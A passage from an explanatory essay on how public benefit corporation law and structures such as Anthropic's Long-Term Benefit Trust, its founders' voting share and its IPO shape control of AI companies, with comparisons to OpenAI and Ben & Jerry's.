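The lawsuit did produce information, and Lipton's work on disclosure is most useful here. According to the Report Card, documents from the case showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also owned equity in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the October deal. An overseer would want to know about these holdings, though they don't prove that OpenAI got bad terms. A House committee is now investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings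 before OpenAI goes public. OpenAI has already filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. If the listing goes ahead, OpenAI will have to make regular disclosures to investors, which the attorneys general will also be able to read.

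## Does a public benefit corporation bind an AI company to its mission?

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it had started as a charity. They lack that leverage over Anthropic, which has been a for-profit company since 2021. Both are now Delaware public benefit corporations, but only the PBC statute and its own founding documents bind Anthropic to its mission.

### What the statute asks of directors

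A public benefit corporation can pay profits to its shareholders like any other company, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 365 requires the board to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, but it doesn't rank or weight them.

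Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the charter's 2021 wording, which referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither wording would help a judge decide whether Anthropic should have released a particular model. With a benefit this broad, "you can always defend every decision", Professor Dammann of the University of Texas says in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

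The law also gives directors strong protection. They satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This is close to the business judgment rule. Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a model for six months, at a cost of billions, because tests suggest it could help someone build a weapon. An investor who sued would almost certainly lose. An investor would probably also lose if the board saw the same tests and released the model anyway, reasoning that a less careful competitor was about to release something similar.

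Delaware companies can also adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for this purpose. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, objects that such clauses protect "the very decisions a mission-controlled entity most needs to police". The statute does allow a stricter charter that treats a failure to balance as disloyalty.

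Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses its own success. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, nobody outside the company has to check the report, and the company doesn't have to publish it. OpenAI must publish one every year only because of its agreement with California. Lipton's complaint about securities disclosure also applies here, because only investors have a right to the information even though the public is supposed to benefit.

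### Two million dollars of stock

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit can't sue it for neglecting them, because its directors owe them no duty. Under section 367, only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

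Stockholders of a listed company worth $1 trillion can sue if they own $2 million of its stock, which is 0.0002% of the company. For listed companies, the threshold is either 2% of the company or $2 million, whichever is lower, and 2% of this one would cost $20 billion, which very few investors could afford. The percentage test matters only for listed companies worth less than $100 million. If the trillion-dollar company were private, the plaintiffs would need the full $20 billion.

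Anthropic has just moved from one rule to the other. In May 2026, when it was still private, investors valued it at $965 billion, so a lawsuit would have required a stake worth roughly $19 billion. It went public in November, selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, 24,097 shares are enough to sue. The same rule will apply to OpenAI if it completes its planned listing.

So a campaign group with a modest endowment could now buy enough stock to sue. It would still have to follow the usual rules for suing on a company's behalf, which generally require a plaintiff to have owned stock when the board made the disputed decision. The case would also be very hard to win, because section 365 sets a standard that is forgiving to directors. Investors who think the board has been too cautious can use the same section, and they have more to gain from a lawsuit.

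### What can a board refuse?

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status seems to work better as permission to pursue a mission than as a constraint. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the status gives its board "legal latitude". An ordinary board also has a lot of latitude, but it has to connect its decisions to stockholder value in some way, while a PBC's directors can say openly that they gave up profit to protect the public.

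Being a PBC could matter a great deal in a takeover. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, an ordinary company's board must in some circumstances sell to the highest bidder. Dammann told Engadget he was fairly confident that this doesn't apply to PBCs, but Professor Dorff of UCLA cautioned that nobody has litigated the question. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school cites Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation, and its directors accepted Musk's offer, then sued him when he tried to back out. A PBC's board could more easily have rejected the offer because of what he might do to public debate, but it could also have accepted.

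Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Dorff similarly thinks the charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements matter a lot, because they can protect a company's purpose strongly or hardly at all.

Lipton's one known remark on this question, the footnote in her 2024 review, is that benefit corporations exist only if shareholders want them to. It is hard to find anything else from her on PBCs or on AI companies that use the form. Delaware law largely supports her point. Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed a two-thirds vote to become an ordinary corporation. The current statute has no special rule, so the board and a majority of the voting stock can normally make the change.

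Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit status in Nevada with very little notice. In May 2025, before news of the change became public, its lawyers still claimed that status in its lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026).

Lipton argues that directors mostly follow the people who can replace them. If she is right, public benefit corporation status should change little at a company whose ordinary investors elect the board. This is an inference from her work on other companies, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic, where ordinary investors elect almost none of the directors.

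### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic's mechanism for keeping to its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, but this one is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated aim.

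By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four, a majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four was vacant. The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

Investors could also get rid of the trust through a mechanism that Anthropic calls a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". It lets a large enough majority of stockholders fire the trustees, but Anthropic had not published the full details when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no clause in the charter letting other shareholders override the trust,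 and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

The public offering gave most of the remaining power to Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders' company holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the other directors. The public could buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share, while Anthropic's business partners mostly hold nonvoting stock.

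The activist fund Potomac won its fight at PLX with the votes of other shareholders. A similar fund could persuade every public investor in Anthropic and still be unable to elect any director against the founders' wishes. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic told investors they might find directors and managers hard to replace.

Employees also have a special class of stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. They might use it to defend the mission, but many of them presumably also own stock with monetary value, as OpenAI's employees did.

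Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile investor usually has to win at least two annual elections to take over a board with staggered terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after those founders leave, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

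None of this removes the pressure to make money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. The company will have to earn the difference or raise it from investors, who can decline to buy more stock even if they can't vote. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they want to get rich. But they still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price gives them more to donate.

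### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of these arrangements usually expect the people in charge of the mission, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians, to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter also worry about the opposite case, in which investors can't remove the guardians. Such guardians answer to nobody, and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. They may therefore both hurt investors and defeat their own aims, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

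Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors ended up making the sales they had objected to harder to stop.

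Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. After Altman's return, some of the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start potential competitors.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Both cases could also be read as showing that the directors had too little power to finish what they started. Unilever could defeat the Ben & Jerry's directors because it had kept control of the company's operations and finances, and OpenAI's directors lost because Microsoft and the employees could carry on without them. But this reading doesn't help investors much, and it would be a frightening argument for giving more power to people whose judgment turned out to be bad.

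Fried and Reiter think a kill switch reduces the danger to investors but makes guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote before Anthropic published its plans for the founders' and employees' votes. If Mowshowitz has read those plans correctly, Anthropic's trustees now have to worry about the company's staff as well as its investors.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic arguably faced such a test in February 2026, when it clashed with the Department of Defense. According to the LexBlog article, OpenAI had the most elaborate governance in the industry but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic's governance was less elaborate, and the article credits the company's resistance to its leader. Both companies were PBCs at the time, and the form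 allowed both responses, as the text of the statute would suggest.

Competition limits what even a determined board can achieve. Fried and Reiter warn regulators that guardians at one or two companies will do little for society, because companies without guardians will rush to take the profitable work the others turn down. Anthropic seems to see its position similarly. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that can improve itself.
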